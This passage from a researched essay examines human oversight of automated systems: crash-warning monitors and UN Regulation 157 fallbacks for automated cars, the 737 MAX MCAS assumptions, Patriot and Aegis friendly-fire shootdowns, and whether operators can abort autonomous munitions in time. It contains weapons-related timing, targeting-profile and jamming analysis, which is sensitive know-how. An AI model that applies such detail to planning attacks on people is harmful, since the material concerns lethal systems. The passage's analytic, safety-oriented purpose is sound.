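| Safe runs with a false warning | 42 of 50 | 26 of 33 |
| **1% threshold:** crashes with a warning | 21 of 25 | 64 of 99 |
| Safe runs with a false warning | 30 of 50 | 4 of 33 |

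At the looser threshold, the monitor gave a warning before every crash except one, but also in most of the runs that ended safely. False warnings accumulate because the monitor checks 20 times a second. An average highway run contained more than 400 checks, so a 5 per cent false-positive rate produces about 20 false positives per run.

The highway warning time is also hard to interpret. The network was trained to recognise the last three seconds before a crash, but the median warning came 4.2 seconds before one, when the situation was still safe by the study's labels. In some cases the network may have detected early signs of danger, and in others it may have given a false alarm that happened to precede a crash. Cheng and colleagues caution that a longer warning time is not always better.

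The intersection result is more convincing. The new monitor and a simple rule based on time to collision both gave a warning before every crash there, but the monitor's median warning came 2.8 seconds ahead, compared with only 1.1 seconds for the rule. The monitor was also better at telling dangerous moments from safe ones in both scenarios. A 2.8-second warning would still be of little use to a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over, but it would be more than enough for automatic braking, which needs one second of warning at 50 km/h.

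Crashes made up a third of the highway runs and three quarters of the intersection runs. They are much rarer on real roads, so a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct there. Cheng and colleagues try to improve the monitor by searching the simulator for situations it gets wrong and retraining it on them. With six hours of simulation for each method, this beat random sampling and a search for crashes by up to 13.2 F1 points on dangerous situations the monitor had previously missed. F1 is a 100-point score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangers detected.

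Any monitor of this kind depends partly on the software it checks. If the software never detects an object, its messages contain no direct trace of one, though inconsistent messages might still reveal an error. In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg over several seconds, a kind of pattern that a monitor could plausibly learn to treat as a danger sign.

### Monitoring the driver

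A car can also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Under the United Nations regulation, a lane-keeping system must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. While the driver stays in the seat, the system must detect at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it doesn't, it warns the driver and then issues a takeover request within 15 seconds.

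Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after giving those signs. The request could come 45 seconds later, and the car might not begin to stop until ten seconds after that. By then, at 130 km/h, it would have travelled about two kilometres. The car is driving itself throughout, so the delay does harm only if the car meets something it can't handle.

People blink while they watch films, so these signs show that a driver is awake but are weak evidence of what the driver has noticed. The regulation is stricter during a takeover request, when gripping the wheel switches the system off only if the driver's gaze or head position shows attention to the road or mirrors. This guards against accidental handovers, since many drivers grab the wheel by reflex when an alarm sounds, although firm enough steering or braking can still override the system. The car must also stop showing films and games on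 its own screens as soon as it makes the request. It cannot do the same for a phone in the driver's hand, and handheld devices are among the most consistent causes of slow takeovers.

The experiments and crashes described earlier provide little direct evidence that driver monitoring shortens takeovers or prevents crashes. Every driver who had to avoid the obstacle on Victor and colleagues' test track got reminders to watch the road, so the experiment had no comparison group without reminders. Ford's alerts did not prevent the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

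Driver monitoring is more clearly useful when it makes the car act. A camera can detect that the driver is asleep and trigger a stop, though it can't make a sleeping driver understand the traffic within three seconds.

### Braking and stopping without the driver

Regulation 157 requires two kinds of automatic fallback: hard braking to avoid an imminent collision, and a gentler stop when nobody answers a takeover request.

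UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, treats a collision as imminent once braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer prevent it. The car must then act at once, braking fully if necessary. It may swerve across a lane marking only if that is at least as safe as braking.

During an emergency manoeuvre, the regulation lets the car stay in control until the danger has passed, and lets it weaken or block any driver input that would itself cause a collision. This could protect people from a driver who wakes up and presses the wrong pedal, as one of Victor and colleagues' participants did. But if the software has detected a danger that isn't there, the driver may be unable to stop the braking straight away.

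If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car performs what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. The sequence below assumes that the car stays at 130 km/h for ten seconds and then slows at 4 m/s².

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | shows a visual signal and adds sound or vibration | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | makes the alert stronger and includes vibration | 144 m |
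| 10 s at the earliest | turns on its hazard lights and begins to stop | 361 m |
| about 19 s | stands still and cannot move off without manual input | 524 m |

The period between the request and the manoeuvre is the transition phase. The car keeps driving and may slow down. If it cannot continue past a point known in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h this gives the driver a time budget of about 19 seconds, nearly three times the seven seconds common in experiments. If the driver never responds, the car stops by itself, so a failure to respond does not on its own cause a crash.

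This guarantee does not cover unpredictable events, such as a load falling off a lorry. In those cases, the system has to make the request as soon as it detects the problem and avoid any immediate collision by itself. After a severe technical failure, it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds.

These timings are in the 01 series of amendments, which took effect on 4 January 2023. UNECE has continued to add supplements. UNECE's *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal, put forward for a vote in June 2026, to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under a broader regulation on automated driving. UNECE plans a vote in March 2027 on another supplement, which would clarify the rules for systems that drivers can activate in more than one territory.

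### When stopping is dangerous

An automated car that stops in a motorway lane can be hit from behind, as the stationary Honda in San Antonio was. On a slower street, a stopped car can block an ambulance. On a railway crossing, it would be much safer to keep moving.

Regulation 157 requires a system that drives faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder or another safer place. The system should stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. If traffic or a fault rules out a lane change, it stops in its own lane. It also aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which gives drivers behind more time to react.

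Moving to a safer place can also do harm, as when the Cruise taxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. The regulation on lane-keeping systems forbids a car that has completed a minimum risk manoeuvre to move off without manual input. Koopman recommended a similar precaution for Cruise, though the rule is easier to apply in a car with a driver on board. After an emergency stop that avoids a collision, however, the regulation allows the car to drive on by itself.

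Regulators may find it hard to learn how often a fallback makes things worse. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on a draft of the broader UN regulation, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a safe stopped state when it needed to, but not one that stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. The draft did not define an unsafe place to stop.

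### What the 737 MAX certification assumed

A design that relies on a person to step in also relies on an assumption about how that person will respond. The NTSB's September 2019 safety recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, examines such an assumption after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 together killed 346 people.

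In both aircraft, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. An automatic function called MCAS then adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the faulty reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes.

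Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. It followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in assuming that pilots would readily recognise the problem and take "immediate action" to correct it. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the unwanted movement of the tail, not the faulty sensor reading that could cause it or the other effects of that reading. In the accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said in remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation that the pilots had responded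 differently from what Boeing and the FAA had expected.

Another crew met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They responded correctly by switching off the electric trim, though only after several nose-down movements, and completed the flight. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched it off, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and power to the system seems to have returned shortly before the crash.

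Because "immediate" doesn't specify a number of seconds, the gap between assumed and actual responses can't be compared directly with drivers' takeover times. The problem with the test also applies to cars. A volunteer who answers one clear takeover request in a simulator has an easier task than a car owner who hears several alarms at once, and the owner has far less training than an airline pilot. The NTSB recommended that aircraft manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault before relying on a prompt response, and that the FAA develop better ways to test such assumptions.

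### Better takeovers, or none in an emergency

Designers of automated cars can make human takeovers work better by giving drivers more time to respond, alerting them more clearly and monitoring them more closely. Alternatively, they can design the car never to rely on a takeover when a hazard is urgent, and to use the driver only for situations that can wait.

The argument for improving takeovers is that a person can catch errors the car does not detect. It is also cheaper, because the carmaker can keep the driver as the backup instead of building a second braking or steering system. The burden falls mainly on the driver, who has to stay ready for an event that may never happen and put up with reminders and false alarms. Even a driver who is watching the road may act too late, as some did on Victor and colleagues' test track.

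A car that never relies on an urgent takeover avoids those human limits, but it has to recognise the hazard itself. It needs better sensors, backup systems and probably lower speeds, and if it brakes readily, it will sometimes brake when there is no hazard. If the emergency braking relies on the driving software's predictions, it also shares their errors. A separate braking system can help, as Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggested, but it and the driving software must not interfere with each other.

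UN rules use both approaches. The regulation on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, covers Level 2 systems and leaves the driver in charge throughout. Regulation 157 requires the car to handle urgent hazards at Level 3. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Drafters were still amending the fallback requirements of the new UN regulation, number 185, shortly before the vote. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Because the system itself has to meet that standard, a manufacturer could hardly satisfy it by relying on a person to correct the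 system's mistakes in an emergency.

A car that is legally required to avoid collisions may still be unable to avoid them all. Regulation 157 allows for this outside the conditions it specifies. If a pedestrian crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, the car must avoid a collision only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Above that, it must take measures to make a collision less likely. The Tempe crash would fall just outside the stricter requirement, because Herzberg was walking at nearly 6 km/h and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

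The evidence favours automatic braking when a hazard is only a few seconds away, because too many drivers take longer than that to respond. For a motorway exit half a minute ahead, handing over to the driver is reasonable, provided the car can stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. Neither approach works well when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong judgement and the driver trusts it.

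## Air defence systems that misidentified friendly aircraft

A car that has misjudged the road can usually stop without hurting anyone, but an air defence crew has no option that safe. Holding fire may let a real missile kill people, and firing may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at another about a minute later.

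### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how it works and why he came to distrust the way the Army used it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s.

The battery's radar detects an object and begins a track, a continuing record of its position and movement. Software then classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so one could be aimed at the battery.

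An operator also identifies the track as friend, unknown or hostile, or leaves this to the software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the identity depends on the object's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to identification friend or foe (IFF). IFF is a coded radio challenge that only friendly aircraft can answer correctly.

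The operators see the result on a display in the control station. They compare it with information from other sources and apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may fire. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it can grant or withhold permission to fire.

In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out and ranks threats, but the battery fires only if an operator, who is "in the loop", sees a reason to authorise it. In automatic mode, the battery fires at any target that meets its settings unless an operator halts it. That operator is "on the loop" and has to find a reason to stop before the launch. In either mode, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

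Hawley objects that automatic mode is almost all-or-nothing, with few chances for an operator to influence what the software does. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The risk of hitting the wrong object mattered much less in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft and more ambiguous tracks.

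The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to handle each step. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Hawley reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and two destroyed friendly aircraft. The Army considered this 18 per cent friendly-fire rate unacceptable. With so few engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The rate also excludes friendly aircraft that batteries tracked but did not attack. Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents because they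 include one in which a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site.

The Tornado was the first aircraft lost. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, so the operators saw what looked like a weapon that could destroy their radar. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The crew had no warning that the classification might be wrong. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information never reached crew training or operating procedures. Crews still believed the software would not confuse an aircraft with an anti-radiation or ballistic missile, so they had little reason to override it. *Patriot Wars* does not explain why the identification checks failed to show that the Tornado was friendly.

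It is also unclear whether a person authorised the shot at the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This would have to mean the Tornado, because Hawley describes the F/A-18 shootdown as automatic. But Hawley also writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders looked for a way to "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that at least some batteries were already in that mode.

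To solve this, the commanders put the launchers on standby. The software could then stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone made it ready, which gave people a chance to check each target again.

The F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Radio interference caused a radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

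The missile was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by direct impact. The seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. His 2007 report gives a simpler account, in which Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for prevention because a correct IFF reply might have exposed a misclassified aircraft, but a false track has no aircraft to send one.

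An Army board of inquiry found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias. It is hard to judge between them because *Patriot Wars* gives no decision time in seconds for either shootdown and the board's reports are classified. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, came closest to giving a figure when he loosely described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

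A hypothetical interceptor averaging 1,000 m/s would reach a target 20 km away in 20 seconds. To abort the engagement in that time, an operator would have to doubt the software's identification of the target as a ballistic missile, find evidence against it and send the command.

### Hawley's diagnosis

Vane asked Hawley's team how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. They answered that, long before the war, Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the operators to handle the rest. Nobody had worked out in detail what those tasks were or whether people could be expected to do them. Over 25 years of upgrades, the operators' job gradually became supervising software, but the Army did not change its training or staffing to match.

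After the Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, crews learned to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". They trained largely through drills with a correct sequence of steps. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in important posts at the batteries and battalion headquarters.

Automation complacency was part of the problem, which Vane had described as a lack of vigilance. But even an operator who watches the display constantly may see only a track labelled as a missile. To reject the label, the operator has to know how the software classifies objects and where it tends to go wrong. Hawley concludes that if a crew lacks this expertise, a system with a human veto is in practice fully automatic.

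The nine successful engagements are consistent with Hawley's diagnosis, because a crew that always trusts the software will be right whenever the software is. He also warned of these problems in a 1992 working paper, and a specialist from the Army's inquiry later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. That makes his diagnosis more convincing than one made only after the accidents, though this account comes from Hawley himself and he did not publish the paper until 2005.

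The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing and surprising scenarios. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

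### The Gettysburg shootdown

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. That night the group had already shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones launched by the Houthis in Yemen, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea), the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first crew ejected and survived, and the second missile missed. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

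People on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than friendly, and the first was then mistaken for a cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several faults that could have contributed. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same kind, adds others in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the investigation finished and relied on unnamed sources, so his details are less certain.

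| Means of identification | What went wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | failed intermittently; operators on duty did not know | TWZ |
| Link 16, a data link that shares aircraft positions | out for about three hours that evening, and often unreliable | Air Force Times |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft | not working | Station HYPO |
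| The cruiser's radar | reduced coverage while a helicopter landed | TWZ |
| A radar aircraft overhead | problems with its radar | TWZ |
| An operator who recognised the jet's radar signals | his report got stuck in the computer system | Station HYPO |

Eyer also writes that one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. When the radar detected the jet again after the landing, the crew identified it as an incoming missile. If this is right, the error resembles the loss of Elaine Herzberg's tracking history in Tempe.

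The Gettysburg uses Aegis, the Navy's combat system for tracking and engaging threats, which can fire with or without human approval. Neither TWZ nor Air Force Times reports which mode it was in. But the investigation treats the launch as the commanding officer's decision, which suggests that a person authorised it. The automation probably contributed mainly by failing to identify the aircraft as friendly.

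Aegis also has an automatic safeguard against this mistake. According to Eyer, it sends an IFF challenge before any missile launch and blocks the launch if it receives a valid reply. But Eyer reports that some replies became stuck in the ship's software. Such a fault could disable the automatic check and also mislead the person deciding whether to fire.

### One minute to stop the second missile

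The crew of the second F/A-18 saw the first missile explode and then saw the cruiser launch another. The launches were about a minute apart, and some people in the strike group already had reason to think something was wrong.

At 11:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on the track that the ship had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who had the authority to stop the engagement on the admiral's behalf, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. According to Eyer, someone on the carrier had also announced over the air defence radio that the first jet was friendly, but did not insist.

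An order within half a minute of the first sign of trouble might have prevented the second launch, but this is uncertain because the published times are accurate only to the minute and the radio call may have come after the second missile was in the air. An order after five minutes could have prevented only later shots. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This fits with the battle watch captain's silence only if somebody else made the calls.

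The second crew survived, although no one stopped the missile. The pilot used the afterburners to speed away, and the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

The Navy at first wrongly described a single jet "flying off" the carrier. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* relayed a source's correction that two jets had been lining up to land. The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and the cruiser crew's failure to speak up forcefully. It does not mention the equipment faults that the investigation describes, but officials discussed them with reporters. They said that the IFF problem affected other ships and that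 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

The investigators held the commanding officer responsible but said that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risks properly. Eyer had expected the Navy to blame only the captain, much as Elish would predict for the operator closest to an automated system.

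### Organisation or time pressure

Patriot and Aegis have almost the same capabilities, so Kahn and colleagues use them to compare how the Army and Navy treat automation. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on.

| What the software does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies tracks as friend, unknown or hostile | automatic identification mode | identification doctrine |
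| Selects threats for a person to engage | semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Fires unless a person halts it | automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The Army encouraged crews to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the software could do it. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction, but it also required crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply arrived. On a ship with faulty IFF, that rule could make a friendly aircraft a target.

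The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and expected an attack, reported a military aircraft descending. They failed to take in what the software was showing them, rather than trusting it too much.

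Two services and a few accidents are too few to separate the effects of organisation from those of time pressure. Patriot crews in 2003 were mostly defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond than aircraft do. Kahn and colleagues also compare the services' practices rather than their error rates.

In 2003 the standby rule gave people an extra chance to think before the F/A-18 launch, but it did not help because the officer who ordered the launchers to be made ready did not realise that they would fire. On the Gettysburg, a few more seconds that night would not have made up for earlier problems. IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) writes that the ship deployed with known faults in both and in the Cooperative Engagement Capability. The cruiser had also operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

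The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that officials repeatedly called the incident preventable despite the pressure of combat. Organisation seems to explain more about why the crews accepted a wrong identification, while time pressure explains more about why nobody corrected it before the launch. The two interact, because h, the time people need, depends on how well they are trained and whether they speak up. One minute was too short for the Truman's staff that night, but it might have been enough for a better-prepared staff.

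### The cost of waiting

Ships in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile, as Fortune (2024) reported. The exact limit depends on how far away the crew detects it. Suppose that a missile flies straight at the defenders at speed u from a distance D. The interceptor averages speed w and has to destroy the missile at least k away. The latest time to launch, counted from detection, is

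(D − k)/u − k/w

The table's figures are invented but plausible, and they assume an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s. The last row assumes that the crew wants to see whether the first interceptor has hit before launching another, and needs five seconds to find out.

| | Cruise missile | Ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 25 km | 60 km |
| Speed | 300 m/s | 1,500 m/s |
| Minimum distance for interception | 3 km | 10 km |
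| Latest launch | 70 s | 23 s |
| Latest launch that allows a second try | 60 s | none |

Against this cruise missile, the crew can spend a full minute on identification and still have time for two tries at shooting it down. If they wait up to ten seconds longer, they have time for only one, and after that the missile gets through. Against the ballistic missile, they have at most 23 seconds, and they have to launch any second interceptor before they know whether the first has hit.

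If four of these cruise missiles arrive together and one operator needs 20 seconds to check each, the checks take 80 seconds, longer than the crew has. For this reason, Hawley accepts automatic fire against a mass attack by ballistic missiles. He also warns that operators who trust the software too little can do harm.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of use. Fortunately, no more missiles came that Patriot needed to shoot down.

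### When the aircraft may be civilian

The number of people at risk on each side affects how sure a crew should be before it fires. Let p be the probability that an unidentified contact is a missile. If it is one and the crew holds fire, M people die on average. If it is an aircraft and the crew fires, all A people on board die. Firing costs fewer lives on average when

p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a missile would kill 30 people on the ship if the crew didn't fire. If the approaching object is either a missile or a fighter with a crew of two, firing saves lives on average once the chance that it is a missile exceeds about 6 per cent. If it is either a missile or an airliner carrying 290 people, that chance has to exceed about 91 per cent. The calculation ignores the ship's other defences and the legal protection of civilians, but it shows that a firing rule suited to open sea, where the only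 aircraft are military, could be disastrous near an airline route.

An analysis published by The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that this kind of mismatch contributed to the shooting down of two civilian aircraft, one by the Aegis ship Vincennes and the other by a Russian-made Tor-M1 missile system. It concludes that the level of automation was wrong in both cases because of a misjudgement about whether the forces were in open conflict. For the Vincennes, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kahn and colleagues' view that Aegis worked and its crew misread it.

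The Patriot and Gettysburg cases involved military aircraft, which carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment designed to identify them to their own side. The Gettysburg's crew also had a data link and colleagues on the carrier who knew that the jets were friendly. Civilians on the ground have no IFF, so a weapon that attacks people or vehicles would lack one of the best checks available to these crews.

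The 18 per cent error rate from 2003 can't be applied to such weapons, because it describes one system in a few weeks of war. The argument for firing quickly is also hard to apply to them. A Patriot crew that waits too long may be hit by the missile it was checking, whereas a crew deciding whether to attack a parked vehicle can often keep watching it.

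## Overriding an autonomous weapon before it fires on civilians

Once a weapon has selected a parked lorry by itself and begun its approach, a person has until it strikes to stop it. If a family is loading furniture into the lorry, the person has to notice them in that time.

The error begins with a target profile, a description of the kind of object the weapon may attack. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that people choose the category of target before launch and the weapon then searches for matching objects. The operators may be right that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the weapon still has to distinguish a rocket launcher from a lorry.

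That judgement is easier for some profiles than for others. The Harpy, a munition that dives into radars, searches for the signals of known air-defence radars, so it detects the feature that defines its targets. Software that recognises vehicles from camera images relies on features that the target type usually has. A row of tubes on a flat bed suggests a rocket launcher, but it could also be a lorry carrying drainpipes. Even when the software correctly identifies a launcher, the strike can kill civilians standing beside it.

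### From selection to abort

If a weapon wrongly matches civilians to its target profile, an operator can intervene only if the weapon sends back a picture, and some weapons have no radio link. The operator then has to look at the right screen, recognise the people on it as civilians, decide to stop the attack and send an abort command. The command has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to be able to carry it out.

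In an invented example, a loitering munition (an expendable drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into) selects a lorry 600 metres away and flies at it at 50 m/s. It would hit after 12 seconds, and it accepts an abort command until two seconds before impact. The video takes one second to reach the operator, who needs four seconds to recognise the civilians and two more to decide and press the abort button. The command takes half a second to reach the munition.

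| Seconds after selection | Operator is watching | Operator looks 5 s late |
|---|---|---|
| Selection appears on the screen | 1 | 1 |
| Operator looks at it | 1 | 6 |
| Operator recognises civilians | 5 | 10 |
| Operator sends the abort | 7 | 12 |
| Abort reaches the munition | 7.5 | never |
| Latest effective moment | 10 | 10 |
| Impact | none | 12 |

An operator who is watching from the start stops the munition with 2.5 seconds to spare. In the last column, the operator spends five seconds on another weapon's screen, recognises the civilians just as the deadline passes and presses the button at the moment of impact. Because of the video delay, the screen still shows the lorry 50 metres away at that moment.

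The human response times are assumptions. Drivers take over in 2.7 seconds on average, but they do not have to identify a person from moving aerial video.

The munition needs two seconds, c, to get clear. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s², about twice gravity, it moves ½ × 20 × 2² = 40 metres in two seconds but only 10 metres in one. A warhead that explodes 10 metres away can still kill. The operator might be able to abort later if the munition can make its warhead safe in flight. Teledyne FLIR claims that the fuze on its Rogue 1 lets the operator disarm the weapon during or after flight, according to Shephard Media's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025).

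A gun leaves much less time. Suppose that an automatic gun with the same operator and the same link opens fire two seconds after it selects a target, when the operator has been looking at the picture for one second. The abort arrives 7.5 seconds after selection. At ten rounds a second, the gun has fired 55 rounds by then. The operator can still shorten the burst, but cannot stop the rounds already fired.

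### Speed, distance and picture quality

For an abort to work, this munition has to select its target at least 9.5 seconds before impact if the operator is watching, or 14.5 seconds if the operator looks five seconds late. The minimum distance from the target at selection grows in proportion to the munition's speed.

| Speed | Shortest distance, operator watching | Shortest distance, operator 5 s late |
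|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 285 m | 435 m |
| 50 m/s | 475 m | 725 m |
| 100 m/s | 950 m | 1,450 m |
| 250 m/s | 2,375 m | 3,625 m |

A weapon that selects its targets from farther away gives the operator more time but a less detailed picture. With a camera that has 1,280 pixels across a 20-degree field of view, the picture at 600 metres covers a strip about 212 metres wide, and a person half a metre wide spans three pixels. At 200 metres the same person spans nine pixels, but the munition is then four seconds from impact and can be aborted for only two more seconds.

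The operator may therefore be unable to see the error for part of the approach, even when looking straight at it, and this period is the delay d. Zooming in to a 5-degree view would give each person 12 pixels at 600 metres, but the view would be only about 52 metres wide there and could miss people walking towards the lorry.

### Several weapons for one operator

The operator in the example can look up to 2.5 seconds late and still intervene in time. Suppose one person supervises n of these munitions, where n is at least two, looking at each screen for three seconds in turn and staying with any screen that shows a selected target. If a munition can select a target at any time, the chance that the operator notices soon enough is (3 + 2.5) / (3n).

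| Munitions per operator | Chance that the abort is in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 8 | 23% |

An alarm at every selection would draw the operator to the right screen at once. But judging one target and sending the abort takes six seconds, so if two munitions wrongly select targets less than 3.5 seconds apart, the operator can stop only one. Frequent alarms for correct selections would also encourage automation complacency.

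Manufacturers and armies are planning for much larger groups. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) quotes the Turkish company STM as describing tests of its Kargu-2 munition in swarms of up to 20. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, in January 2026 Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, though nobody has independently verified the claim. A person who can send 200 drones to a destination would still be unable to check 200 targets in ten seconds.

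### When the link fails

Jamming can remove the operator's veto altogether. In the example, the link has to last for 7.5 seconds, until the munition is 225 metres from the lorry. If a jammer near the target cuts the link at 300 metres, one second before the operator presses the button, the munition never receives the command.

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, the operator loses control of it wherever the enemy jams.

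The war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards weapons that can continue an attack after losing contact with their operator. Hindustan Times reports that the two armies jam so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Usually, an operator finds and designates the target, and onboard software then holds the lock for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. In tests in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required drones to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone flying at 50 m/s covers 500 metres in ten seconds.

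These drones are not autonomous weapon systems under the definition used here, because a person chose the target. But that person approved the attack only for the scene they last saw. If a bus pulls up beside the armoured vehicle after the link has failed, the drone will still attack.

A possible compromise is to let a weapon that loses its link continue only against a target that a person has already approved, and only for a few seconds. In all other cases it would break off the attack. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable so that jamming cannot cut the link. Russia adopted them on a large scale for that reason, but a cable that carries steering commands could also carry an abort command while it is intact.

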